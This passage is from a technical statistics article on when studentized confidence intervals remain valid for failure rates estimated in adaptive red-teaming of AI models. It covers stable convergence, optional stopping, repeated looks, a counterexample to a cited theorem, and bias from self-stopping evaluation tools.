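Theorem 3.2 supplies this because its convergence is "stable", a stronger property that Alfréd Rényi introduced. *A central limit theorem for the realised covariation* (2017) defines stable convergence to mean that, for every fixed event $B$, the probability that $B$ occurs and the statistic is at most $x$ converges to the corresponding probability for the limit. The limit theorem therefore has to hold within subsets of runs as well as over all runs together. For example, if $B$ is "the first prompt produced a failure", the scaled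 errors approach a normal distribution with variance 0.24 within those runs and one with variance 0.0196 within the others. Barczy and Pap (2023), in *A multidimensional stable limit theorem*, warn against confusing this with convergence to a "stable distribution", which is an unrelated idea.

Barczy and Pap also quote the result that justifies the division. If one sequence converges stably, and a second converges in probability to a variable that the underlying history determines, then the two converge jointly. One may therefore take the ratio of the limits:

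$$\frac{S_n}{\sqrt{Q_n}} = \frac{S_n/\sqrt n}{\sqrt{Q_n/n}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\eta Z}{\eta} = Z.$$

Studentizing works without a fixed variance because, although the scale $\eta$ may differ from run to run, each run contains enough data to estimate its own $\eta$. In the example, all prompts after the first have the same failure probability, so the practical Wald formula estimates the same quantity as $Q_n$, and the tester doesn't need to know any $p_t$.

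Statisticians use the same argument in dose-finding trials. *Random Norming Aids Analysis of Non-linear Regression Models* (2019) considers a two-stage trial in which the average response of a small first group determines the dose for the second. If the second group grows while the first stays the same size, the estimate converges to a mixture of normals, because the first group's average remains random. Dividing by the random scale gives a standard normal limit, but the proof needs the stronger version of Slutsky's theorem that stable convergence allows.

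The division requires $\eta^2$ to be positive. If the tester settles on prompts that the model always answers in the same way, $Q_n/n$ tends to zero and the argument no longer applies. This is the same problem as in the deterministic case, except that here it may develop during a run.

When $\eta^2$ is positive, stable convergence gives conditional as well as marginal coverage. The limit $Z$ is independent of the history, so in long runs the interval has about 95% coverage within any fixed subset of runs with positive probability, such as those that began with a failure. The event that defines the subset must stay the same as $n$ grows. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover "runs whose final failure count was unusually high", since that event depends on the whole run and changes with $n$.

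### A short exploration phase

Bibaut and Kallus give a standard example of an estimate that is normal under one scaling but not under another. An experimenter chooses between two options, called arms, which for a red-teamer might be two styles of attack. In the first $t_0$ rounds, the experimenter picks each arm with equal probability. After that, the arm with the better average over those rounds gets probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other gets $\varepsilon$. The outcomes of both arms have the same mean $\mu$ and variance 1, so each arm is equally likely to come out ahead. The probability $g$ of choosing arm 1 after the first $t_0$ rounds is therefore $1-\varepsilon$ in half of all runs and $\varepsilon$ in the other half.

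One way to estimate the mean of arm 1 is inverse-probability weighting. Each outcome $L_t$ from arm 1 counts with weight $1/g$, each round spent on arm 2 counts as zero, and the estimate is the average over all $T$ rounds. Every term then has mean $\mu$ given the history. Its conditional variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_t=1\}\,L_t^2}{g^2}\,\Big|\,\text{history}\right]-\mu^2 = \frac{1+\mu^2}{g}-\mu^2,$$

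where $A_t$ is the arm chosen in round $t$. With $\mu=0$ this is simply $1/g$. If $t_0$ stays fixed while $T$ grows, the exploration rounds become negligible, and the error multiplied by $\sqrt T$ converges to an equal mixture of two normals with variances $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon$. (The mixture formula printed in Bibaut and Kallus has different variances, $2+(1-\varepsilon)^2/2$ and $2+\varepsilon^2/2$, but these contradict the conditional variances that the same passage gives in words, which agree with the calculation here.)

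For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the two variances are 1.11 and 10. An interval based on their average, 5.56, would have nearly 100% coverage when arm 1 takes the lead in the exploration phase and about 86% when it falls behind.

The other estimate is the plain average of the $N_1$ outcomes from arm 1. Bibaut and Kallus show that its error multiplied by $\sqrt{N_1}$ converges to a standard normal variable, which follows from Theorem 3.2. The error is $S/N_1$, where $S$ is the sum of the deviations $L_t-\mu$ over the rounds in which the experimenter chose arm 1, so multiplying it by $\sqrt{N_1}$ gives the self-normalized sum $S/\sqrt{N_1}$. The deviations are martingale differences, and their squares add up to approximately $N_1$ because the variance is 1. The fraction $N_1/T$ converges in probability to $g$, which is random but settled once exploration ends.

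Whether the limit is normal depends more on how we scale the error than on whether we use the plain or the weighted average. If we multiply the error of the plain average by $\sqrt T$ instead of $\sqrt{N_1}$, it also converges to a mixture, with variances $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon$. And if we divide the error of the weighted average by a standard error computed from its own squared deviations, it too becomes standard normal in the limit.

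However, weighting can violate the theorem's first condition. If the experimenter chooses an arm that had only about a $1/T$ chance of being chosen in that round, the outcome gets a weight of about $T$ and could outweigh all the others combined. Bibaut and Kallus expect designs suited to weighting to keep selection probabilities well above $1/T$, with the probabilities typically falling no faster than about $1/\sqrt T$.

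### Saco's simulation

Saco tested the weighted case in a simulation called Design A. In the first 50 units, called the burn-in, each unit gets the treatment with probability 0.5. If the estimated effect in the burn-in is zero or positive, every later unit gets the treatment with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.2. Outcomes have mean zero in both groups, with variance 9 under treatment and 1 under control, so there is no true effect and the sign of the burn-in estimate is pure chance. Each later unit's score is its outcome divided by the probability of the treatment it got, with a minus sign for controls. The long-run variance of the scores is

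$$\frac{9}{0.8}+\frac{1}{0.2} = 16.25 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{9}{0.2}+\frac{1}{0.8} = 46.25.$$

Saco compared the Studentized interval with one that always used the average of these, 31.25. The coverage rates below come from 1,000 simulated experiments at each size, with sizes between 250 and 2,000 units, including the burn-in.

| Treatment probability after burn-in | Long-run variance | Studentized | Fixed variance |
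|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16.25 | 95–97% | 99–100% |
| 0.2 | 46.25 | 94–95% | 89% |

The fixed-variance results match the normal distribution's predictions. The interval is too wide by a factor of $\sqrt{31.25/16.25} = 1.39$ in the first regime, which gives 99.3% coverage, and too narrow by a factor of 0.82 in the second, which gives 89.3%. The average is 94.3%, and Saco found between 93.8% and 94.7% over both regimes together, so anyone who checked only overall coverage would have seen almost nothing wrong.

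In these simulations, the Studentized intervals were on average about as long as intervals that used the correct variance for each regime, which a real experimenter wouldn't know. In a second simulation, with the treatment probability constant at 0.6, the Studentized and fixed-variance intervals had nearly identical lengths and coverage.

Design A is an easy test, though, because Saco left the 50 burn-in units out of the estimate and the treatment probability never changed after them. The remaining scores are independent draws with a single variance, so the textbook central limit theorem applies within each regime. The simulation shows that a fixed variance can be wrong and that the right one can be estimated from the data, but it does not test a design that keeps adapting while the scored data are collected.

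### When the variance never settles

In these examples an early event fixes the variance for the rest of the run. As a run gets longer, $Q_n/n$ approaches a number set by that event, so $Q_n/n$ converges in probability to a random value.

In some designs, $Q_n/n$ converges only in distribution, which is a weaker property. Suppose a tester with a budget of $n$ queries uses weak prompts for the first half, then continues with them if round $n/2$ produced a failure and switches to sturdy prompts if it produced a pass. At every budget, $Q_n/n$ is close to 0.24 with probability 0.6 and close to $(0.24+0.0196)/2 = 0.13$ with probability 0.4, so its distribution converges. But the choice of prompts for the second half depends on round 100 when the budget is 200, and on round 1,000 when the budget is 2,000. Even if both testers received the same responses, the variance at one budget would not predict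 the variance at the other, so $Q_n/n$ does not converge in probability to any random variable $\eta^2$.

Theorem 3.2 doesn't apply to this design. We can't simply weaken its second condition to require only that the sum of squares converge in distribution, because *On limit theorems for fields of martingale differences* (2018) notes that Hall and Heyde's book contains a counterexample. Mathematicians are still looking for weaker conditions. *Central limit theorems for martingales-III* (Rémillard and Vaillancourt, 2025) proves a limit theorem that does not require the quadratic variations to converge in probability, but the limits it considers are mixtures of processes with jumps, and an interval based on 1.96 needs a standard normal limit.

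Hall and Heyde's Theorem 3.4 deals with such designs in another way. It needs neither nested histories nor a limit for the sum of squares. Instead, there must be some side information $G_n$ from which one could work out the final quadratic variation almost exactly. In the simplified form that Bibaut and Kallus give, the other main requirement is that a person who had $G_n$ from the start would still be almost unable to predict the surprises:

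$$\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}\left[X_{n,t}\mid \text{history}, G_n\right] \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t=1}^n \left(\mathbb{E}\left[X_{n,t}\mid \text{history}, G_n\right]\right)^2 \to 0,$$

both in probability. Without $G_n$ each of these expected values would be exactly zero. If in addition no single term dominates and the quadratic variation stays away from zero, $S_n/\sqrt{Q_n}$ converges to a standard normal variable.

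In the halfway example, $G_n$ is the result of round $n/2$. It determines which prompts the tester uses in the second half, and therefore almost completely determines $Q_n/n$. But it includes only one of the $n$ surprises, so the first sum has a single nonzero term, of size at most $0.6/\sqrt n$. Both sums go to zero as the budget grows, so the Studentized statistic is approximately normal even though the variance never settles.

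Now suppose the tester bases the switch on the whole first half, continuing with weak prompts only if at least 60% of the first $n/2$ responses were failures. The variance again takes one of two values, but we can now infer from it whether the surprises of the first half had a positive or a negative sum. If the sum is positive, the first half contributes about 0.28 to $S_n/\sqrt n$ on average, compared with a total standard deviation between 0.36 and 0.49. A larger budget doesn't reduce this contribution, so the condition fails, and $S_n/\sqrt{Q_n}$ need not be normal even if $Q_n$ measures the variance perfectly.

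For the two-armed design, Bibaut and Kallus show that the condition holds if exploration takes up a share of the run that shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, but fails if that share stays constant. For example, it holds if 100 rounds out of 10,000 go to exploration and that number grows in proportion to the square root of the total. They regard the condition as "relatively tight" because it matches how the plain average of an arm behaves in both cases.

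This dividing line affects Saco's theorem, whose proof relies on a limit theorem that requires the variance to grow, the ratio $Q_n/V_n^2$ to approach one, and the fourth moments to stay under control. That limit theorem does not require the variance to converge in probability and has no counterpart to the condition on side information. Saco cites Theorem 3.10 of Hall and Heyde as the source, which bounds the speed of convergence and includes a term for the distance between the predictable variation and a fixed number. The two-armed design with a long exploration phase meets all three of Saco's requirements and still has a non-normal limit. The claim that Studentized inference is valid "without variance stabilization" is therefore too broad, though it is correct for designs that satisfy Theorem 3.2 or Theorem 3.4, such as Design A.

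### Speed of convergence and rare failures

A limit theorem gives no indication of whether 200 queries are enough. For that we need a Berry-Esseen bound, which limits the largest difference between the distribution function of the statistic and that of the normal distribution, $\Phi$. Fan and Shao proved one for self-normalized martingales. Scale the terms so that their variances add up to about 1. Then for any $r>1$ for which the moments exist,

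$$\sup_x\left|\,\mathbb{P}\left(\frac{S_n}{\sqrt{Q_n}}\le x\right)-\Phi(x)\right| \le C_r\left(\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb{E}|X_{n,t}|^{2r} + \mathbb{E}\left|V_n^2-1\right|^r\right)^{1/(2r+1)},$$

where $S_n$, $Q_n$ and $V_n^2$ refer to the scaled terms and $C_r$ depends only on $r$.

The first sum measures how large the individual terms are. For a stationary sequence it is of order $n^{1-r}$. With $r=2$ and a constant conditional variance, the whole bound shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds. Outcomes of 0 and 1 have moments of every order, so $r can be larger, which brings the rate closer to the $n^{-1/2}$ usual for independent data. But the constant $C_r$ changes with $r$ and Fan and Shao don't give its value, so the bound can't give a coverage figure for a particular evaluation.

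The second term measures how far the predictable variation is from a fixed number. It doesn't shrink if the variance differs from run to run, even in cases where Theorem 3.2 guarantees a normal limit. If an early event fixes the variance, applying the bound separately to the runs in each regime avoids this problem. For designs that keep changing, Fan and Shao's result gives no convergence rate.

Fan and Shao also showed that no better bound of this form is possible, using an example, originally due to Erich Haeusler, in which the error comes from adaptivity. All the terms but the last are independent and normal. The size of the last term depends on the sum of the earlier ones. If that sum is slightly above zero, the last term is just large enough that half of the time it brings the sum to zero or below. If the sum is below zero, the last term is zero. The last term is small and has mean zero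 given the history, yet it makes the final sum slightly more likely to be negative than positive.

In safety testing the first term is usually the greater concern, because failures can be rare. Suppose every prompt has the same failure probability $p$. With $r=2$ the scaled terms give

$$\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}\,X_{n,t}^4 = \frac{(1-p)^3+p^3}{n\,p(1-p)} \approx \frac{1}{np} \quad\text{for small } p.$$

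The quality of the normal approximation depends on $np$, the expected number of failures, rather than on the number of queries. By this measure, 10,000 queries at a failure rate of 0.05% are no better than 50 queries at 10%, since both give five expected failures.

We can calculate the effect exactly for the tester who commits to one half of the bank. With 200 queries in the weak half, the expected number of failures is 120, and the 95% interval covers the path rate about 94.9% of the time. With 200 queries in the sturdy half, the expected number is 4. The interval contains the true rate of 2% when the run produces between 2 and 10 failures, which happens 90.8% of the time. Using $Q_n$ with the true $p$ instead of the Wald formula gives the same range and coverage.

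The misses in the sturdy half are also lopsided. In 8.9% of runs the model fails at most once and the whole interval lies below 2%, while the interval lies above 2% in only about 0.25% of runs. The estimate and its standard error rise and fall together, so a run with few failures produces a narrow interval around a number that is too low. When failures are rare, a Studentized interval that misses usually makes the model look safer than it is.

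When fewer than about three failures are expected, no version of the interval based on the sample variance can have 95% coverage. With three expected failures, roughly 5% of runs contain none. Those runs give zero-width intervals that miss the true failure rate, and these misses already make up the 5% that a 95% interval allows.

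## When does the interval miss too often although its variance is estimated correctly?

A Studentized interval can miss too often even when its variance is estimated correctly. This happens when the tester's later choices depend on how far off the estimate is at that point. Runs with large errors may then end up with less variance than runs with small errors, and dividing their large errors by small standard errors produces too many extreme values.

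### The variance clock

Rootzen (1983), in *Central Limit Theory for Martingales via Random Change of Time*, proves the martingale central limit theorem by measuring time in accumulated squares instead of rounds, so that the time after $n$ rounds is $Q_n$. On this time scale, a martingale with small individual terms behaves approximately like Brownian motion, a continuous random path $B$ whose value at time $v$ is normal with mean zero and variance $v$, and whose later movements are independent of its earlier ones. The sum of the surprises is then roughly $B(Q_n)$, and the self-normalized sum is roughly $B(Q_n)/\sqrt{Q_n}$.

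In the two-half bank, a query advances the clock by 0.24 on average if the prompt is weak and by 0.0196 if it is sturdy. The clock therefore runs about 12 times as fast on weak prompts, so the tester controls its speed by choosing prompts.

If we read the path at a clock time $v$ that is fixed in advance, or random but independent of the path, $B(v)/\sqrt v$ is exactly standard normal. The time is nearly independent of the path for the tester who commits to one half of the bank after the first response, because that single response sets the speed of the clock but has almost no effect on the sum. If the time depends on where the path has gone, the ratio is no longer standard normal. In the extreme case, someone who watches $B(v)/\sqrt v$ and stops as soon as it passes 1.96 will always report a value of at least 1.96.

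Under mild conditions, the sum $B$ at a data-dependent stopping time still has mean zero, and its variance is still the expected clock time. The interval can nevertheless miss too often because stopping this way makes the numerator and denominator of the studentized ratio dependent.

Most safety evaluations have a fixed number of queries, but this does not fix the amount of clock time, so a run can in effect stop early. If the tester moves to prompts on which the model almost never fails, the clock nearly stops while the queries continue. Analysts who follow the audit checklist in Saco rule out optional stopping by confirming that they computed intervals only at the planned sample size, and a run like this would pass that check.

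### Leaving a category early

Suppose a tester plans 1,000 queries in one category of prompts, all with the same failure probability. The previous version of the model failed on 30% of them, and the new version, unknown to the tester, does too. After 100 queries, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. If the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors away from 30% (below 21% or above 39%), the tester concludes that the rate has changed and uses the other 900 queries on other categories. Otherwise, the tester finishes all 1,000. Either way, the tester reports a 95% interval for the category, with a standard error that is correct for the number of queries made.

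Write $Z_1$ for the standardized error after 10% of the queries and $Z$ for the standardized error after all of them. In the normal approximation,

$$Z = \sqrt{0.1}\,Z_1 + \sqrt{0.9}\,W,$$

where $W$ is standard normal and independent of $Z_1$. The interval misses if $|Z_1|$ exceeds 1.96, since the tester then stops and reports it, or if $|Z_1|$ doesn't exceed 1.96 but $|Z|$ does. The probability of a miss is

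$$\begin{aligned}
&P(|Z_1|>1.96) + P(|Z_1|\le 1.96,\ |Z|>1.96)\\
&\quad= 0.05 + \left(0.05 - P(|Z_1|>1.96,\ |Z|>1.96)\right)\\
&\quad= 0.05 + (0.05 - 0.0051) = 0.0949.
\end{aligned}$$

The error rate is now about 9.5% instead of the nominal 5%. We get 0.0051 by integrating the joint normal distribution of $Z_1$ and $Z$, which have correlation $\sqrt{0.1}=0.316$. We can check it roughly by hand. When $|Z_1|$ exceeds 1.96, its average size is 2.34. A run that starts there and continues to the end has an expected $Z$ of $0.316\times 2.34=0.74$ with a standard deviation of 0.95, so it finishes beyond ±1.96 about 10% of the time. Since 5% of runs start there, about 0.5% of all runs would be beyond ±1.96 at both points.

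A tester looking for failures is more likely to leave a category that looks safe. Suppose the tester leaves only if the observed rate is below 21%. The upper limit of the interval then lies below the true rate with probability

$$0.025 + 0.025 - P(Z_1<-1.96,\ Z<-1.96) = 0.05 - 0.0025 = 0.0475,$$

or about 4.75% instead of 2.5%. Misses in the other direction remain at about 2.5%. Almost all of the extra error therefore makes the model look safer than it is.

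The error is slightly higher when the tester checks earlier. With a check halfway through, the two-sided error is 8.3%, because the early and final results share half their data. As the check moves towards the start, the two results become nearly independent and the error approaches $1-0.95^2=9.75\%$. A short exploration phase was harmless in the earlier design because the experimenter kept sampling both arms, so the early data became a negligible part of the total. When a tester abandons a category, the final estimate for that category uses only the early data.

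Intervals for the path rate of the whole run also miss too often, though the effect is smaller. Suppose the tester spends the first 10% of a run on weak prompts, then switches to sturdy ones if the standardized error exceeds 1.96 in absolute value and otherwise continues with weak ones. Variance still accumulates on the sturdy prompts, but more slowly. In the runs that switch, the first phase supplies 58% of the final variance, and an interval based on $Q_n$ misses the path rate about 6.4% of the time.

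### Repeated looks

Statisticians have long known this problem from clinical trials, where researchers check accumulating results and may stop when they find a significant difference. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that a nominal 5% error rate rises to 14.2% after 5 equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000 (reported in *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook). *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a longer list.

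| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

The last row follows because, given enough time, the ratio $B(v)/\sqrt v$ for a Brownian motion $B$ exceeds any fixed number. A tester who is willing to wait can therefore always find a moment when the interval excludes the true rate.

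*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports simulation results that agree with the old calculations. It simulated 20,000 school trials with no true effect, testing after every 10 pairs of pupils. Of these trials, 19.5% had produced a false positive by the tenth test and 37.6% by the hundredth.

Checking that the sample is large enough before stopping at a significant result doesn't help much. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which concerns experiments on websites, simulated experimenters who stop only when the result is significant and a sample-size calculator indicates that they have enough data. Because the calculator used the effect observed so far, a large effect that arose by chance also made the sample seem sufficient. The error rate was still more than double the nominal 5% at 10,000 observations.

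The standard remedy is to use a stricter level at every look. Pocock calculated that ten equally spaced tests at the 1.06% level give an overall error of 5%. In 1974, McPherson had already found nearly the same threshold, 1.07%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. For the category example, with one look at 10% and one at the end, replacing 1.96 with about 2.23 brings the two-sided error back to 5%.

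But these corrections assume that looks at the data are planned. McPherson wanted trial protocols to specify their number and timing. *Sequential Analysis* describes a more flexible method that lets researchers move or add looks, as long as the results don't prompt the change. A red-teamer who drops a line of attack whenever it seems unpromising repeatedly breaks that condition. Confidence sequences don't require such a schedule because they remain valid at every possible stopping point.

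Before such methods became routine, medical researchers often had no plan either. In a survey of 40 cancer trials described by Pocock, 33 investigators had analysed results while their trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Long exploration

In these examples, the tester stops when the error is large. A rule that responds to the direction of the error has a different effect, as we can see in the two-armed design of Bibaut and Kallus, where the arm that looked better during exploration gets probability $1-\varepsilon$ afterwards. If exploration takes up half of the run, the standardized error of arm 1's average converges to

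$$\frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt2}Z_1 + \sqrt{g}\,Z_3}{\sqrt{\frac12+g}}, \qquad g = \begin{cases}1-\varepsilon & \text{if } Z_1>Z_2,\\ \varepsilon & \text{if } Z_1\le Z_2.\end{cases}$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the standardized errors of the two arms during exploration, and $Z_3$ is the standardized error of arm 1 afterwards. All three are independent and standard normal. If $g$ were constant, the expression would also be standard normal, but $g$ depends on $Z_1$. The experimenter samples arm 1 less after bad luck, so the bad luck remains a large part of its average, and more after good luck, which dilutes the good luck.

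With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exploration phase makes up 36% of arm 1's data after good luck and 83% after bad luck. The limit has a mean of about −0.09, so arm 1's average tends to be too low. If the arms are attack styles and the outcomes are failures, the estimated failure rate is too low on average.

The two-sided interval nevertheless has exactly 95% coverage in the limit. For any given size of $Z_1$, with its sign unknown, arm 1 is equally likely to lead or to trail, because $\Phi(z)+\Phi(-z)=1$. The size of the exploration error is therefore independent of the choice of $g$. Since $Z_3$ is symmetric, the size of the final error has the same distribution as for a normal variable. The misses are split unevenly, with the upper limit below the true mean about 2.8% of the time and the lower limit above it about 2.2% of the time, instead of 2.5% each.

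The same reasoning applies to the tester who spends half a run on weak prompts and continues with them only if at least 60% of the responses were failures. The true rate is 60%, so this rule also depends only on the sign of the error. An interval based on $Q_n$ misses 2.53% of the time on one side and 2.47% on the other. The limit is not normal, but the difference is hardly noticeable at the 95% level. Coverage is much worse when the rule depends on the size of the error.

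### A counterexample to Saco's theorem

Saco claims a standard normal limit without variance stabilization (Theorem 5.14). This claim relies on Theorem A.1 in the paper's appendix, which requires growing variance, a ratio $Q_n/V_n^2$ that approaches one, and controlled moments. These conditions allow the total variance to depend on the error. We can build an experiment that meets all three conditions but does not have a standard normal limit, using the outcomes and scores from Saco's Design A, where the outcome variance is 9 under treatment and 1 under control.

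In the first half of the run, each unit gets the treatment with probability 0.5, so the variance per unit is $9/0.5+1/0.5=20$. Let $Z_1$ be the standardized error at the halfway point. Since the true effect is zero, $Z_1$ is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so the platform can compute it. If $|Z_1|>1$, the platform uses a treatment probability of 0.8 for the second half, which gives a variance of 16.25 per unit. Otherwise it uses 0.2, which gives a variance of 46.25. The final estimate includes every unit.

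This design satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 5.14. Units arrive independently, every probability is known and logged, the probabilities stay between 0.2 and 0.8, and the set of scored units is fixed in advance. The variance per unit is at least 16.25, so $V_n^2$ grows in proportion to $n$. The scores have bounded fourth moments, so the other two conditions hold. The switching point depends on the planned length of the run, which Saco explicitly allows.

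Let $w$ be the first half's share of the total variance. It is $20/36.25=0.552$ if $|Z_1|>1$ and $20/66.25=0.302$ otherwise. The Studentized statistic converges to

$$T=\sqrt{w}\,Z_1+\sqrt{1-w}\,Z_2,$$

where $Z_2$ is the standardized error of the second half, independent of $Z_1$. Its mean is zero by symmetry. Given $Z_1$, the expected value of $T^2$ is $wZ_1^2+(1-w)=1+w(Z_1^2-1)$. Averaging over $Z_1$ gives

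$$\mathrm{Var}(T)=1+0.552\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Z_1^2-1)\mathbf 1\{|Z_1|>1\}\right]+0.302\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Z_1^2-1)\mathbf 1\{|Z_1|\le1\}\right].$$

The two expected values add up to zero because $\mathbb{E}[Z_1^2]=1$. The first equals $2\varphi(1)=0.484$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, so the second is −0.484. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(T)=1+0.484\times(0.552-0.302)\approx1.12.$$

The theorem is false as stated because a standard normal variable has variance 1. The mistake is in Theorem A.1. When $Q_n/V_n^2$ is close to one, we can replace one variance by the other in the denominator, but $S_n/V_n$ needs a further condition to be normal, such as those in Hall and Heyde's Theorems 3.2 and 3.4.

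Coverage in this example is moderately too low overall, at 93.9% by numerical integration for the nominal 95% interval. It differs more between the two regimes, at 86.6% when the variance ends up low and 97.3% when it ends up high. Saco criticized this kind of pattern in fixed-variance intervals.

If the platform swaps the two regimes, so that a large error leads to more variance, $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ falls to 0.88 and coverage rises to 96.1%. A larger contrast between the regimes makes the distortion worse. With the same cutoff, $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ can reach 1.48 if the second half contributes almost nothing after a large error and almost everything after a small one.

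One could also derive the true limiting distribution for a particular design and use its quantiles in place of 1.96. *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments* (2025) does this for experiments with two stages. Its formulas weight the stages, and the second stage's weight may depend on the first stage's results. This approach requires knowing how the first stage determines the second, which is realistic when software chooses the prompts but much less so when a human red-teamer does.

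### Designs that adapt throughout

Saco's simulations still support the method. Unlike Design A, Designs C1 and D keep adapting while they collect the scored data.

Both use a more elaborate score than plain weighting. A regression model predicts each unit's outcome with and without the treatment, and the score is the predicted effect plus a weighted correction for the prediction error. To keep the errors a martingale, the model that scores a unit may use only data from earlier units. Saco calls this predictable scoring. In practice, the analyst divides the run into consecutive blocks and scores each block with a model fitted to the blocks before it.

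In Design C1, each unit has 20 characteristics and the run has five blocks. The estimate excludes the first block. In later blocks, units with a larger predicted effect get the treatment with a higher probability, always between 0.1 and 0.9. Saco simulated 1,000 experiments at each of five sizes from 250 to 5,000 units. Coverage with predictable scoring was between 94.4% and 95.7%.

Saco also scored the same experiments with a model fitted once to the full sample, so that each unit's own outcome influenced its prediction. Coverage was only 82.1% with 250 units and 88.7% with 500, but reached about 94% with 2,000 or more. With 250 units, these intervals missed more often than the predictable ones even though they were almost three times as long.

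Design D updates its probabilities after every 100 units, using one of two common rules that favour the treatment with the better predicted outcome. With predictable scoring, coverage was between 93.9% and 95.8% across both rules and all sizes. A version that ignored the time order when fitting the models did about as well in this design.

These results show that an experiment can adapt continually and still give good intervals. But neither design puts much strain on the theorem. In both, the outcomes have the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ with and without the treatment, for any given type of unit. If the predictions are accurate, the noise contributes

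$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1\pi+\frac1{1-\pi}\right)$$

to the variance of the score, where $\pi$ is the probability of treatment. This doesn't change if we replace $\pi$ by $1-\pi$. One of the rules in Design D always gives the favoured treatment the same high probability, so the clock runs at about the same speed whichever treatment is ahead.

In Design C1, the speed depends on the size of the predicted effect, but it varies by only about 4% once the predictions are accurate, because the true effects lie between −0.2 and 0.2, which keeps $\pi$ between 0.40 and 0.60. The variance therefore nearly stabilizes, and the ordinary theorems already predict good coverage.

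None of Saco's designs combines unequal variances with a policy that depends on the scored data. Red-teaming normally involves both, because prompts differ in how often they cause failures and the goal is to find prompts that cause them.

### Tools that stop by themselves

Some evaluation methods use the data to decide when to stop sampling. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes sending each prompt many times to estimate how often the model fails on it. In the experiments, the estimates changed little after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Broadwater therefore suggests increasing the number of samples "only until reliability estimates stabilize", which would reduce costs "while preserving interpretable reliability guarantees". The main comparison of four models instead fixed the number of samples per prompt at 100, 50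 or 20, depending on the temperature.

An estimate of zero causes trouble because it looks very stable. Suppose a prompt fails 5% of the time, and the evaluator stops after 20 samples if there have been no failures but otherwise continues to 100. The first 20 samples contain no failures in $0.95^{20}\approx 36\%$ of cases, and all of these produce an estimate of 0%. If the evaluator always stopped at 20, the same share of estimates would be zero, but the others would be high enough to bring the average to 5%. Under the stopping rule, the evaluator takes 80 more samples whenever the first 20 contain a failure, which dilutes the early failures and lowers the average estimate to 3.6%.

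Averaging the estimates over many such prompts doesn't remove the bias; it only narrows the interval around 3.6%. Broadwater predicts the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the estimated rate by the expected number of queries. For 100,000 queries, the prediction would be about 3,600 failures on average, while the true expected number is 5,000.

If the prompts are equally difficult, dividing all failures by all samples avoids this bias, because the differences between outcomes and their expected values still sum to zero on average after stopping. If their difficulty varies, the weak prompts get more samples and therefore too much weight, which is the selection problem again.

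*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a method for evaluating models on software engineering tasks, instead uses the width of the interval to decide when to stop. The evaluator sets a minimum number of runs, a target width and a token budget, then continues until the 95% interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. In a case study on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, each run covered the whole benchmark, with a minimum of 30 runs and a target width of one percentage point. The evaluation stopped after 30 runs for one model and 67 for the other.

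Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is much safer than stopping when the result is significant. The width depends mainly on the variance, and for a narrow target the evaluator can almost predict the stopping point. A nearly fixed stopping point does little harm to coverage. In the case study, the second model's standard deviation of 2.04 percentage points implies about 64 runs, close to the actual 67.

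The problem is worse with pass/fail outcomes and a wider target, because the interval's width also depends on the estimated failure rate. An interval near 0% is narrower than one near 20%, so the evaluator stops sooner when failures happen to be rare. The earliest stopping points below are for a prompt with a true failure rate of 12%, using the Wilson interval that Ortin recommends for pass/fail outcomes, a minimum of 30 runs and a target width of 10 points.

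| Failures so far | Stops after | Upper limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 runs | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 51 runs | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 63 runs | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 73 runs | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 82 runs | 11.9% | 0.9% |

In all five cases the upper limit is below 12%, and their combined probability is 4.2%. With a fixed sample of about 160 runs, roughly the number required for an interval 10 percentage points wide at this failure rate, the corresponding probability is between 2% and 2.5%.

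Ortin writes that the stopping rule and the coverage of the interval "should be reported and assessed together". For a rule this simple, an evaluator can assess the coverage before the test by simulating the rule at several plausible failure rates. This is harder for a red-team run, because the evaluator would also have to simulate the tester's decisions.

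## What do the results of de la Peña, Lai and Wei add?

When nobody can simulate the tester's decisions, the evaluator needs a guarantee that doesn't require a model of them. Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei found conditions on the collected data under which ordinary estimates still converge and have normal errors. Victor de la Peña, Lai and others later derived error bounds that hold at every sample size, whatever rule the tester follows.

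### Two conditions for adaptive regression

Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, study regressions of the form

$$y_i = x_i^\top\beta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the experimenter may choose the inputs $x_i$ after seeing all earlier outcomes, $\beta$ is the unknown vector of coefficients, and the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are martingale differences. The matrix $G_n=\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top$ records how much information the inputs provide. Its smallest eigenvalue belongs to the combination of coefficients about which the data reveal least.

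*Stochastic Regression Model with Heteroscedastic Disturbance* (Chang and Lin, 1995) restates the condition for consistency, which is that the smallest eigenvalue goes to infinity faster than the logarithm of the largest. If the errors also have a bounded moment of some order above two, the least-squares estimate converges to $\beta$ with probability one.

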